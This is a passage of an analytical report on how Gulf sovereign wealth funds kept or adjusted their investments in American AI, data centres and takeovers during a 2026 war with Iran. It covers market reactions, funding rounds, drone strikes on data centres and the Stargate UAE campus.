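In June, with the oil exports still blocked, KIA helped launch Helix Digital Infrastructure, an American AI infrastructure company. The other first investors included the private equity firm KKR, the chip maker Nvidia and the power company Vistra. Helix had more than $10 billion in long-term capital commitments, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), Vistra's law firm.

Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, have to arrange buildings, electricity and network connections, often through different suppliers. Helix offers to coordinate all of this for them. Reuters' *KKR launches $10 billion AI infrastructure company with Nvidia, Vistra* reported that Helix's chief executive, Adam Selipsky, previously ran Amazon's cloud business.

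The launch announcements did not break down the $10 billion by investor, so KIA's share could be anywhere from a modest sum to several billion dollars. The negotiations may also have begun before the war. But KIA joined the project while the government was short of cash, and the project will tie up KIA's money for years. This suggests that KIA was not holding back cash in case the state needed it.

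KIA's managing director, Sheikh Saoud Salem Abdulaziz Al-Sabah, called AI infrastructure "one of the defining long-term investment opportunities globally" in the launch statement published by I-Connect007. The money probably came from the Future Generations Fund, which holds most of KIA's foreign investments. If so, Kuwait was investing its savings in American data centres less than three months before it authorised itself to borrow from the same fund.

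## How financial markets read the signals

If investors had expected Gulf funds to pull back from the United States, they would have had the most reason to sell US technology shares and shares in the private equity managers that invest Gulf money. There is no sign that the review caused such selling. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, barely moved on 5 March, when the FT published its report, or on 11 March, when Mills and colleagues published theirs.

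### Four trading days

| Date | Nasdaq | Dow Jones | Brent crude | Other news that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March (FT report) | −0.3% | −1.6% | up 4.9% to $85.41 | Broadcom's strong AI chip sales |
| 6 March | −1.6% | −0.9% | up 8.5% to $92.69 | US job losses |
| 11 March (Reuters report) | +0.1% | −0.6% | up | Oracle's strong forecast, record release of oil reserves |
| 12 March | −1.8% | −1.6% | up 9.2% to about $100 | Iranian strikes on two oil tankers |

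The figures come from PTI's *Wall Street Stocks Tumble As Oil Prices Spike Amid Iran War Escalation* (2026), Michigan Public's *Oil surges to its highest price since 2023, and stocks drop* (2026), and two Reuters reports, *S&P 500, Dow end lower as escalating Iran war sours risk appetite* (2026) and *Wall St ends sharply lower* (2026). None of the four mentions the review, and no major news source appears to have linked it to a price movement.

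The Nasdaq's larger falls came a day after each report. Investors might have needed a day to absorb the news, but oil also rose by more than 8 percent on both of those days, and on 6 March the US government announced that employers had cut more jobs than they created. Investors had a separate reason to sell chip shares that day, because Oracle and OpenAI had scrapped plans to expand, according to a market newsletter by Sethi.

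Comparing indexes is a little more informative. Gulf funds had invested heavily in American technology, so fear of their withdrawal should have hurt the Nasdaq more than the broader market. The Nasdaq did better than the Dow on the two publication days and worse on the two following days. But Broadcom and Oracle had supported technology shares on the publication days, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the review's effect.

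The war drove up oil prices and also gave Gulf governments their reason for a review, so the review's effect on markets is hard to separate from the effect of higher oil prices. Separating them would require prices from the minutes after each report appeared, and a comparison of companies that relied on Gulf money with similar companies that did not. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

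### Private equity managers

Shares in private equity and private credit managers fell sharply that month. This fall is the easiest market signal to misread, because Gulf funds are important clients of these firms. PIF, for example, put $20 billion into a Blackstone infrastructure fund, according to Patterson.

But the big managers' shares were falling before the FT report. By 4 March they had made their worst start to a year in more than a decade, according to Bloomberg's *Private Market Titans Warn of Pain as Credit Cracks Widen* (2026). Clients were withdrawing from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, and analysts feared that AI would ruin some of the borrowers. BlackRock's shares fell 7.7 percent on 6 March after it limited withdrawals from one such fund.

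The same worry dominated the following week. Ares and Apollo fell on 11 March on news that JPMorgan had marked down loans held by private credit groups. Morgan Stanley announced that day that investors in a $7.6 billion fund had asked to redeem 10.9 percent of its shares, as InvestmentNews' *Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan turn cautious on private credit as redemptions surge* (2026) reported. The fund redeemed only 5 percent. According to the newsletter Opening Bell Daily, an exchange-traded fund that holds shares in private credit managers dropped 3.4 percent in response, which took its loss for the year to 27 percent. The Gulf review might have added to the selling, but the private credit news is enough to explain the fall.

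### Gulf bonds and US Treasuries

Holders of Gulf government bonds stayed fairly calm. They measure a bond's risk mainly by its spread, the extra yield it pays over a comparable US Treasury bond. In the first week of the war, Saudi and Abu Dhabi spreads widened by about 10 to 15 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), according to GlobalCapital's *Gulf sovereigns' new bondholders are sticking around* (2026). The spread on Abu Dhabi's new ten-year bond rose from 25 to 40 basis points, a difference of $1.5 million a year on $1 billion of debt. Spreads had steadied early in the week, so most of the widening probably came before the FT report on Thursday.

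Gulf bond yields rose 28 to 32 basis points in the war's first ten days, according to a note from the asset manager Mashreq Capital cited by EnterpriseAM. Much of this increase came from the United States, where the ten-year Treasury yield rose 17 basis points, from 3.97 percent on the eve of the war to 4.14 percent on 6 March. Subtracting that leaves a rise of only 11 to 15 basis points for Gulf risk. The price of default insurance rose by about the same amount, 13 basis points for Abu Dhabi and 12 for Saudi Arabia.

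Later in March the spreads reached their highest level in five years, according to a Fitch report covered by Zawya. About six months into the war, bond investor Eric Fine told the Atlantic Council that spreads in the four states had widened only slightly. The two accounts are easier to reconcile because spreads had been very low before the war. Fitch's figures in Arab News' *GCC investment-grade debt spreads return to pre-war levels, Fitch says* (2026) show that the spread on an index of Gulf Islamic bonds fell from around 100 basis points on 23 March to 67 on 15 June, close to its pre-war level. Fitch attributed the fall to easing tensions.

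The review could have moved these bonds in either direction. It might have frightened lenders by revealing strained budgets, or reassured them, because a government that brings money home has more cash to repay its debts. A sale that hurts an American technology company can therefore benefit Kuwait's lenders.

US Treasuries offer a more direct record, since the US government publishes who holds them. Semafor reported that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had reduced their holdings by nearly $17 billion in March. US Treasury's *Major Foreign Holders of Treasury Securities* (2026), which includes later revisions, puts the fall at $14.3 billion:

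| Holder | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | $160.4bn | $152.0bn | $140.1bn | $140.3bn |
| UAE | $120.0bn | $114.1bn | $112.5bn | $118.6bn |
| Japan | $1,239.3bn | $1,191.6bn | $1,209.9bn | $1,143.1bn |

The table does not list Kuwait or Qatar separately. Japan's holdings fell by $47.7 billion in March, more than three times the combined fall for the two Gulf states it does list, and the Miami Herald headlined its report *Japan, China lead declines in foreign holdings of Treasuries in March*. In May both of those Gulf states still held more than they had a year earlier.

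The Saudi decline of $20 billion over three months is noticeable, but the kingdom's central bank manages those bonds, and its total foreign reserves rose in March to $497 billion, a six-year high, according to Semafor. The bank may have held more of its reserves in other assets. Rising yields also lower the market value of bonds, even if none are sold. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the sovereign wealth funds, which were the subject of the review.

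### The Electronic Arts debt

The purchase of Electronic Arts (EA) is a better test, because lenders had to decide in March whether to finance a deal that depended on PIF. The deal was a leveraged buyout, in which the buyers pay part of the price themselves and borrow the rest, and the company they buy becomes responsible for the debt. The buyers planned to contribute $36 billion, nearly $29 billion of it from PIF, and to borrow $18 billion. If PIF had withdrawn, its partners would have had to replace about four-fifths of the buyers' money.

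The lenders knew this and still wanted more debt than the banks had to sell. On 5 March, the day of the FT report, large investors were making early commitments of around $500 million each, according to Bloomberg's *EA Buyout Banks Eye €4 Billion, $10.5 Billion Debt Split* (2026). The banks opened the loan sale on 16 March, five days after the Reuters report, and had more than $19 billion of demand within two days, according to Tracy and Azhar's *Back-to-back Qualtrics, EA debt sales to test debt investors’ appetites* (2026). On 24 March they sold almost $15 billion of loans and bonds after drawing $45 billion of orders, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Shed $22 Billion of Buyout Debt After Record EA Deal* (2026). The remaining $3.25 billion of the package was a loan the banks had started to arrange in January, before the war.

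Lenders did ask for generous terms. The dollar bonds paid 7.25 percent with collateral and 8.75 percent without it, about one percentage point more than bonds with similar ratings, according to Bloomberg's *Electronic Arts’ New Dollar Debt Rallies After $15 Billion Sale* (2026). On $5.375 billion of dollar bonds, the extra point costs about $54 million a year. The banks also kept changing the mix of loans and bonds to suit "fluctuating risk appetite", according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Kicks Off $8 Billion Junk-Bond Sale for EA Buyout* (2026).

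The investors interviewed for Octus' *Electronic Arts Bonds Land Tight of Price Talk* gave reasons for caution other than doubts about PIF, though such doubts could explain some of the extra yield. EA's debt would rise from less than one year's earnings to about 6.8 times earnings, and its managers had never handled so much. Players might spend less on in-game purchases in a weak economy, and Europe might regulate "loot boxes", which are mystery items that players pay for. European investors took comfort from the size of the buyers' own contribution. Tracy and Azhar also described the sale as a test of how lenders would cope with turmoil in technology, where investors feared that AI would disrupt software companies.

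PIF's reliability mattered less to bond buyers because their money would not have gone to EA if PIF had backed out. Davis Polk's *Oak-Eagle AcquireCo notes offerings to finance acquisition of Electronic Arts* says the bond proceeds went into escrow, an account held by a third party, until the takeover closed.

Trading after the sale is more revealing for that reason. The unsecured bond reached 104.25 cents on the dollar on 25 March. If a deal fails, takeover bonds in escrow are normally repaid at about their issue price, which here was 100 cents. Anyone who paid 104.25 cents would then have lost about 4 percent, so the buyers evidently thought the deal was unlikely to fail.

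The deal closed on 4 August (EA, 2026). Bankers had expected it to close in June, but 9fin (2026) linked the later date to regulatory approvals, including a European Union decision due on 30 July, not to any difficulty with Saudi money. The lenders had judged this deal correctly, but their confidence in it is not evidence about deals PIF had yet to sign.

### Gulf money for Paramount

Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery is closer to a test of new commitments. In April PIF, QIA and Abu Dhabi's L'imad signed agreements to provide close to $24 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in TheWrap's *Paramount Secures $24 Billion Commitment From Middle East Sovereign Wealth Funds*. PIF committed roughly $10 billion.

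The three funds had been willing to provide the money since December, but the deal had changed since then and Paramount had not confirmed that they were still taking part. Jared Kushner's firm Affinity Partners and the Chinese company Tencent, which had promised $1 billion, had already withdrawn. The Gulf funds could probably have withdrawn too, so their signing in the second month of a war is fairly strong evidence that Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Abu Dhabi were still prepared to make large investments in the United States. Any of the three governments could still have been reviewing its other plans at the time.

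Paramount's shares rose 3.6 percent on the Monday after the news. The rise may not have been relief that the takeover would go ahead, because the Ellison family, which controls Paramount, and the investment firm RedBird had already promised to cover all $47 billion of new equity if nobody else did. The Gulf money let them share the cost. Bloomberg's *Paramount Asks FCC to Bless Foreign Funding in Warner Bros. Deal* (2026) reports that this money would amount to about 38.5 percent of the merged company's equity. The shares would be non-voting, according to a notice from the US broadcasting regulator, FCC (2026).

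The takeover closed on 6 October, according to *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). The closing alone doesn't prove that the Gulf funds paid in full, because the Ellisons and RedBird stood ready to cover any shortfall.

### Slower investment, or pressure on Washington

Jahangir Aka, the adviser who expected commitments to slow before any sales, told Mills and colleagues that governments would first ask whether their money could do more good at home. Their foreign assets were producing income while the local economy suffered, as a diversified portfolio is supposed to do.

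Aka seems to have been right about sales. Gulf governments found other ways to raise cash, including privately placing nearly $10 billion of bonds with investors in April, according to MUFG. Fine called this a "wartime borrowing machine" and said borrowing in 2026 was on course to exceed that of 2023 and 2024.

The slowdown Aka expected did not appear at first. Hancock found that the funds collectively increased their dealmaking between March and May. This is only weak evidence against Aka's view, because deal counts lag behind decisions.

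The Reuters commentary *Gulf states can make a financial point to Trump* treated the review as a possible way to press Washington. It assumed that Gulf rulers were angry about the war but unwilling to say so publicly. Because the biggest deals were hard to leave, it suggested smaller gestures, such as dropping a Saudi sports company's $4 billion American venture, cutting support for US gas projects or buying more weapons in Europe. It said that selling MGX's stake in OpenAI might hurt the UAE, which needs American chips, more than the United States.

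Little that happened afterwards supports this reading. The commentary had named dropping the EA and Paramount deals as the most visible way to snub Trump, but PIF completed the EA deal and signed up for the Paramount one. Semafor also rejected the idea that the funds would trim their investments to signal anger. The better evidence of pressure is the UAE's reported warning in April that it might sell oil in Chinese yuan, which Fine described as "a classic dollar-loyalty leverage play". If he is right, the UAE applied pressure through the dollar's role in the oil trade rather than through its investments.

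### How much AI spending depends on the Gulf

Other commentators thought investors were paying too little attention to the Gulf. Patterson did not expect Gulf investment to stop, but she worried that nobody could easily replace it. Chinese direct investment in the United States had fallen from more than $55 billion in 2016 to about $3.8 billion in 2025, and the funds of Japan, Norway and Singapore either invest differently or are smaller in total than the Gulf's. If Gulf investment shrank, she argued, American technology companies would have to borrow more to build AI data centres, and shareholders had already begun to dislike such borrowing.

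Jack Selby, who manages money for the investor Peter Thiel's family office, told CNBC that if Gulf states began cancelling data centres, the effect on markets could be "much, much, much larger" than prices implied, according to a summary by TradeBytes. He estimated that the Middle East accounted for about a quarter of the AI investment planned worldwide over the next five years, with half of that quarter meant for data centres in the region.

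Actual investment has been much smaller. Global SWF counted $66 billion of AI investment by sovereign funds worldwide in 2025. That equals 9.4 percent of the $700 billion-plus that the largest US cloud companies were expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to TradeBytes. The two figures cover different years and AI spending was growing quickly, but even if the cloud companies had spent only half as much in 2025, the share would have been about 19 percent. The $66 billion also includes funds from outside the Gulf. If Gulf funds provided half of it and then halved their contribution, AI companies would lose $16.5 billion a year, or about 2.4 percent of the cloud companies' planned spending.

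Selby's estimate of a quarter is hard to reconcile with these numbers. A quarter of $700 billion is $175 billion a year, but seven of the largest Gulf funds invested only $119 billion across all sectors in 2025. His estimate probably includes pledges, many of which were never likely to become investments on schedule.

A small share of the total can still matter a great deal to one company. A cloud company can pay for data centres out of its profits or borrow against them, while an AI developer that loses money needs investors to buy its shares. Patterson and Selby were also describing what would happen if Gulf money left. By December no withdrawal on the scale Selby feared had happened, so nobody can tell from share prices whether investors had underestimated the damage.

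### Cloud companies and AI developers

In a Bloomberg column of 25 March, which Advisor Perspectives republished, Parmy Olson predicted that the war would split the AI industry in two. She thought the large cloud companies were most exposed because they were building data centres that needed cheap energy, and US data centres get about 40 percent of their power from natural gas. The chip maker Nvidia was perhaps in an even worse position. It depends on the cloud companies' orders and on factories in Taiwan, which gets most of its helium, a gas used in chip production, from Qatar.

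Olson thought AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic looked safer because customers were paying for their products. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $19 billion and OpenAI's about $25 billion. They could also postpone the training of new models, which takes far more energy at once than answering customers' questions.

Olson's argument is more convincing about energy than about Gulf money. The developers rent computing power from the companies whose costs she expected to rise, and those companies can pass the increase on to them. OpenAI also relied more directly on Gulf investors than Microsoft or Alphabet did, with MGX co-leading its $122 billion funding round. Gulf funds kept investing in both groups of companies that Olson contrasted. In June, for example, Kuwait's fund joined Nvidia to launch the data centre company Helix.

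AI developers and their suppliers were also closely connected in the stock market. When The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed revenue targets, chip and technology shares came under pressure, according to TradeBytes. Oracle and Nvidia were building capacity that OpenAI was supposed to pay for, so weak sales at OpenAI could hurt them even if nothing changed in the Gulf.

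## How AI companies and data centre investors responded

The war exposed AI companies to two risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all sold shares to Gulf funds and would lose a source of money if those funds spent less abroad. Companies that build data centres in the Gulf faced a more immediate danger, because a drone could hit their buildings even if the funds invested everything they had promised.

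Some AI companies were exposed to the Gulf through both their investors and their data centre projects. OpenAI has MGX as a shareholder and is a partner in Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Elon Musk's xAI took money from Humain, PIF's AI company, after the two agreed to build more than 500 megawatts of data centre capacity together.

### Funding rounds before and after 11 March

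Gulf investors took part in four very large funding rounds in the first five months of 2026:

| Round | Date | Gulf investors | When they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, $20 billion | 6 January | QIA, MGX, Humain ($3 billion) | Before 28 February |
| Anthropic, $30 billion | 12 February | MGX (co-lead), QIA | Before 28 February |
| OpenAI, $122 billion | 31 March | MGX (co-lead) | After 11 March, but talks with Abu Dhabi funds had begun by January |
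| Anthropic, $65 billion | 28 May | MGX, QIA | After 11 March |

xAI (2026) named QIA and MGX in January, and HUMAIN (2026) disclosed its $3 billion on 18 February. By then the rocket company SpaceX had bought xAI, and Humain's stake had turned into SpaceX shares. Anthropic (2026) called MGX a co-lead of its February round and listed QIA among the significant investors. In May Anthropic (2026) listed MGX again, though no longer as a co-lead, and left out QIA. But Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reported that QIA had invested in that round too. Anthropic's list covered only significant investors, so both accounts can be right.

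The two rounds agreed before the war are weak evidence for or against the UAE's assurance on 11 March because the investors were already bound to them, as PIF was to its purchase of Electronic Arts. A new deal is stronger evidence because the fund could have declined it without breaking a contract.

OpenAI's round falls between the two. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had met state-backed Abu Dhabi funds by 21 January, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Meets Mideast Investors for $50 Billion Round* (2026). On 27 February, the day before the war began, OpenAI announced $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, and said in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) that it expected financial investors to join later. One of them was MGX, which OpenAI named on 24 March as a co-lead of roughly $10 billion in additional funding due to close the following week, according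 to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026). MGX had probably studied the investment before the war, but it went ahead with it almost two weeks after the Gulf official spoke to Reuters.

MGX's part of the round was small. If three companies supplied $110 billion of the $122 billion, everyone else supplied $12 billion. OpenAI (2026) said that more than $3 billion came from individuals who invested through banks, which leaves less than $9 billion for MGX, four other co-leads and many other institutions. Even if MGX had provided all of that, its share would have been only about 7 percent.

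MGX's maximum possible share of the OpenAI round rises slightly, to about 10 percent, if conditional money is left out. Amazon will pay $35 billion of its $50 billion only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Without that sum, the round was worth $87 billion. Losing MGX's money would have mattered to OpenAI, but the company could probably have replaced it.

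Anthropic's May round is better evidence of MGX's willingness to invest during the war. Anthropic had completed its previous round only in February, so MGX almost certainly decided to join the May round after the fighting started. MGX also invested at a valuation of $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February.

But MGX had reasons to invest that were unrelated to the UAE's finances. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had grown from $14 billion to more than $47 billion between the two announcements. MGX also already owned shares, and its percentage of the company would have shrunk if it had bought none in the new round. The $65 billion bought about 6.7 percent of Anthropic, so an investor with 1 percent that did not take part would have been left with about 0.93 percent. A government could cut back on property, sport and infrastructure and still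 want its technology investor to buy these shares. The purchase therefore shows that Abu Dhabi could pay for the investments it wanted most, but not that all its plans were unchanged.

QIA's second investment in Anthropic is more surprising, since Qatar had lost most of its gas exports by then. But the size of the investment is unclear, and the fund can use its existing assets to buy AI shares for some time without new gas revenue.

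When Anthropic and OpenAI announced their wartime funding rounds, both named MGX in a list of investors and then wrote about customers and computing power. Neither mentioned the war or the review, or commented on the Gulf as a source of money. A company raising money has little reason to draw attention to an investor that might have less to invest, so this silence does not show that they were confident. xAI had announced its round before the war began.

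### MGX turns to outside investors

Abu Dhabi set up MGX with Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners. Before the war, MGX was aiming for more than $100 billion in assets under management, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026).

By the summer, other investors were paying for part of that growth. On 1 July, MGX announced that its first fund had raised $49 billion, $4 billion above its target, from investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe (The National, *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*, 2026). The investors included Gulf sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and other large institutions (Dina, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, 2026). Dina pointed out that Abu Dhabi had long sent its own oil wealth abroad but had never before relied on outside investors in this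 way.

MGX's use of outside money makes its deals harder to interpret. If half of the fund's money came from outside Abu Dhabi, a $4 billion investment would cost the emirate only $2 billion, and MGX could keep buying at the same rate with half as much state money. The actual split isn't public, and some of the outside money came from other Gulf states, whose budgets were also under strain.

The fund's success could still mean that large investors trusted an Abu Dhabi manager during a war, but they took little war risk because many of the companies MGX buys are American. Some investors had probably signed up before the fighting. According to Reddy, the fund had already invested in 14 companies when it announced the total, and it is unlikely to have bought all those stakes within four months.

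After Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange, an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that MGX's stake showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the 19 November closing price of $97.17, according to Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. The news came at a useful moment, because a UAE delegation was then trying to deepen its ties with American companies, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*.

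An unrealised gain is the difference between what an investor paid for shares it still holds and what they are worth now. MGX receives no cash until it sells, and the gain changes with the share price. Suppose the stake had cost $10 billion and was worth $30 billion. If the share price then fell by 20 percent, the stake would lose $6 billion in value and the gain would shrink by 30 percent, from $20 billion to $14 billion. MGX's actual cost may be very different.

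The spokesperson said that investing over several rounds had given MGX an attractive average price. The valuations support this. If MGX had put equal sums into the February and May rounds, its average entry valuation would have been about $545 billion, well below the midpoint of $672.5 billion, because each dollar bought two and a half times as large a share in February. The February purchase, which MGX had agreed before the war, was therefore the more profitable of the two. The listing came too late to explain any decision MGX made in the spring.

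MGX continued to invest after the fund closed. It bought more Anthropic shares in the listing. Two days before trading began, it disclosed that it had joined a $5 billion funding round for Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind. MGX and its partners also completed the purchase of Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expand it. In France, MGX plans to develop up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity with the state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI developer Mistral. The French plan and the Kuwait fund's investment in the American company Helix both finance data centres far from the Gulf.

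### Drones hit Amazon's data centres

On 1 March, the second day of the war, Iranian drones struck data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. They damaged two in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. It was the first time military action had disrupted the services of a major American technology company, according to *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, Soliman's (2026) analysis for the Middle East Institute in Washington.

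The strikes affected many people who had never dealt with Amazon directly, because banks, payment companies and consumer services in the region ran on its computers. Joseph Farsakh wrote for CSIS that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advised clients to consider moving their work out of the Middle East. That advice could lose AWS business in the long term, since customers who move away may not come back.

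Winston Ma, who teaches at New York University's law school, played down the damage in an opinion piece for Semafor on 13 April. He pointed out that the attacks affected only three of the Gulf's 233 data centres and that operators had rerouted the work.

Three out of 233 is 1.3 percent, but that figure is misleading because it counts a small server building the same as one that supports a national banking system. Customers also often keep a backup copy of their data in a second centre nearby, which protects them much less if drones hit two centres in the same country. Amazon's regional services had not fully recovered when Ma wrote, and were still disrupted in September, more than six months after the attacks, according to the company's updates.

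Iran seems to have regarded data centres as military targets. It published a list of 29 technology sites in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel, including facilities of Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Oracle. Farsakh says that the AWS infrastructure used by Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for the US military, and that Gulf governments had not been meaningfully consulted. If so, a bank in Dubai could lose its computer systems because of what another customer of the same cloud company was doing. Microsoft has since called for international rules to protect data centres.

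The strikes did not lead to a wave of public cancellations. In May Soliman found that the big American cloud companies had mostly kept quiet about their plans in the Gulf, and that some were waiting to see what happened. People in the industry told him that projects could speed up again quickly once the outlook was clearer. But in December the war was in its tenth month and the outlook was still unclear.

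### Brookfield's confirmation and the "risk premium"

A week after the drone strikes, the asset manager Brookfield confirmed that it would go ahead with its $20 billion AI infrastructure partnership with QIA.

Ma, Soliman and Farsakh all cite this same confirmation as evidence that long-term investors were not retreating, so together they offer only one case. Brookfield confirmed the prewar agreement around 8 March, a few days before Reuters reported the review and about ten days before missiles damaged Qatar's main gas plant. None of the three writers mentions a payment or a building site. Brookfield's statement is decent evidence that the first week of fighting had not deterred it, but weak evidence about anything later.

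Steve Witkoff, the US government's envoy, was more pessimistic than Brookfield. At the Miami investment summit in late March, he said that the region faced a "risk premium" because infrastructure such as data centres might be "blown up".

A risk premium is the extra return that investors demand for taking a risk. In an invented example, an investor wants 8 percent a year from a data centre in a safe country, and thinks that a similar one in the Gulf has a 2 percent chance each year of total, uninsured loss. To earn 8 percent on average, the Gulf project must return about 10.2 percent in a year without a disaster (1.08 divided by 0.98, minus 1). On a $30 billion project, the extra 2.2 percentage points come to about $660 million a year, so a fairly small chance of destruction can make an expensive project unattractive.

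According to Soliman, Gulf states provide the capital for many of these projects so that American cloud companies will build there. A Gulf government can accept a return of 8 percent because it wants the data centre for other reasons, such as jobs, technology or prestige. The project then goes ahead and the state absorbs the risk. This may be why the danger had so little visible effect on construction, but it also means the war made the Gulf's AI plans more expensive for the states that were looking for savings.

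In September, Humain was planning to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for data centres in Saudi Arabia, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report on Gulf projects going ahead despite the war. The company, in which Aramco has agreed in principle to take a stake, plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity in the kingdom and said that work was on schedule. MGX had also raised money from outsiders, but it could offer them shares in companies far from the fighting, while Humain's data centres would be within Iran's reach. Humain may find out how much extra return outside investors want for taking that risk.

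### Stargate UAE in late 2026

The Emirati and American presidents launched Abu Dhabi's 5-gigawatt UAE-US AI Campus in May 2025, as described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 leads the project and is building Stargate UAE with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

Reuters put the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) gave about the same figure for the entire campus, but this is probably too low. Soliman estimated that a single gigawatt costs $30 billion to $50 billion, which would put the full campus at $150 billion to $250 billion. Most of that money has not yet been spent, so the UAE could change its plans considerably without abandoning anything it has built.

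Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September that the UAE was quietly revising its plan for a single data centre campus of 10 square miles. Four of them said the UAE would now probably build a network of data centres across the country, and that officials were considering air defences and underground buildings. For the most sensitive data, such as military files, officials were looking at sites inside mountains.

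The original location helps explain why, as it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. In April Iran's armed forces released a video in which they threatened Stargate UAE and showed what they said was its location on a map.

Better air defence would not remove the problem, because a single hit may stop a data centre from working. Soliman counted 5,208 Iranian drones up to 6 May, of which 253, or about 5 percent, hit something. He took this as evidence that data centres can be defended. But if each drone has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, an attack with 20 drones has a 64 percent chance of landing at least one hit. If capacity is spread evenly over five sites, a single hit can disable at most one-fifth of it.

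Soliman had recommended this in May, when he warned against putting gigawatts of capacity into one "target-rich cluster". A network of sites would still let the UAE serve users abroad quickly. He estimated that data takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to users in South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 milliseconds from the US East Coast. An extra hundred kilometres of cable inside the UAE would add only about one millisecond. Training a large model is harder to split between sites, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange data. If the UAE wants to train the biggest models at home, it may have to accept either one large target or an expensive network between smaller ones.

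G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review. OpenAI also reported good progress on construction and the use of AI in the UAE, but did not mention Gulf funding. Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco did not respond, and SoftBank declined to comment.

According to Reuters' sources, Emirati officials began to review their AI infrastructure plans soon after Iran started firing at its Gulf neighbours. This may have been before or shortly after the foreign ministry's assurance on 11 March that the UAE's plans were unchanged. The two accounts can both be true if the UAE still meant to build 5 gigawatts and was only reconsidering where to put them. Reuters' sources were also discussing the design of a building project, whereas the Gulf official had described a review of the funds' investments.

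Work on the first part of the campus continued throughout. State-backed companies took measures to protect the workers at the height of the war, Al-Eqtisadiah reported, and the UAE received its first shipment of Nvidia chips for the campus in May, according to Hancock. On 8 December Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the first two buildings, which will provide 200 megawatts, were complete. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that the site was entering commissioning, in which engineers test the power, cooling and computing equipment before customers use it. The builder, G42's subsidiary Khazna, was also preparing to start the next phase.

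Reuters and Hancock both reported that the first 200 megawatts were due to come online in 2026, while the UAE's embassy in Washington had said 500 megawatts would be online by the end of the year. With three weeks left, the buildings for the first 200 megawatts were finished but not yet in service, and 500 megawatts looked out of reach. Two hundred megawatts is 4 percent of the planned campus. Finishing the buildings during a war was an achievement, but G42 had started this work in 2025, and the harder decisions concern the rest of the campus.

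### A test passed or a bargain changed

Ma thought the Gulf's AI plans had passed their "first major stress test". He argued that critics were wrong to treat data centres as ordinary property investments, because Gulf states see them as part of a national system that includes energy, chips and AI models, and have the money to wait decades for a return. In his view, an attack won't make a state abandon something it considers essential, though it might make a private equity firm leave.

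The argument about motives is plausible, and events since April have mostly supported it. The accompanying evidence that commitments held was much thinner. It consisted of Brookfield's confirmation and the UAE's statement that its plans had not changed. The UAE's statement can't prove that its commitments held, because a test of those commitments should determine whether the statement was true.

Soliman reached a similar conclusion with a more careful argument. He named three advantages that the war had not taken away: patient state capital, cheap energy, and a location close to users in South Asia, East Africa and the eastern Mediterranean. He said he could be proved wrong if Iran responded to American attacks on its power plants by destroying Gulf ones, because the region might then lose its cheap electricity.

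He overstates how much the largest American cloud companies need the Gulf's money. He wrote that no other class of investor pays $30 billion to $50 billion for a single gigawatt, but those companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on AI in 2026. His historical comparisons are also weak. Taiwan built its chip industry under the threat of an invasion that never came, and Ukraine's arms makers grew because the war created demand for their products. A cloud company in Abu Dhabi, by contrast, has been hit, and its customers can use a data centre somewhere else.

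Farsakh disagreed with both about how the war had affected the Gulf's relationship with Washington. He argued that Gulf states had invested in the United States for decades and tied their security to it because they expected protection in return. Then Iran attacked them over a war they had not started and hit American technology on their territory. Advisers in Gulf governments were now asking whether closeness to Washington had made their countries safer or made them targets. He expected Gulf states to seek more independence and better terms.

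Farsakh recommended Qatar and Kuwait as a model because they had kept more distance from American and Israeli policy, and he thought Iran had attacked them less fiercely as a result. But that distance did not protect either country's income. Although Iran fired far more missiles and drones at the UAE, the strikes on Ras Laffan in Qatar did more lasting economic damage than anything that happened to the UAE, and Iran bombed Kuwait again in July.

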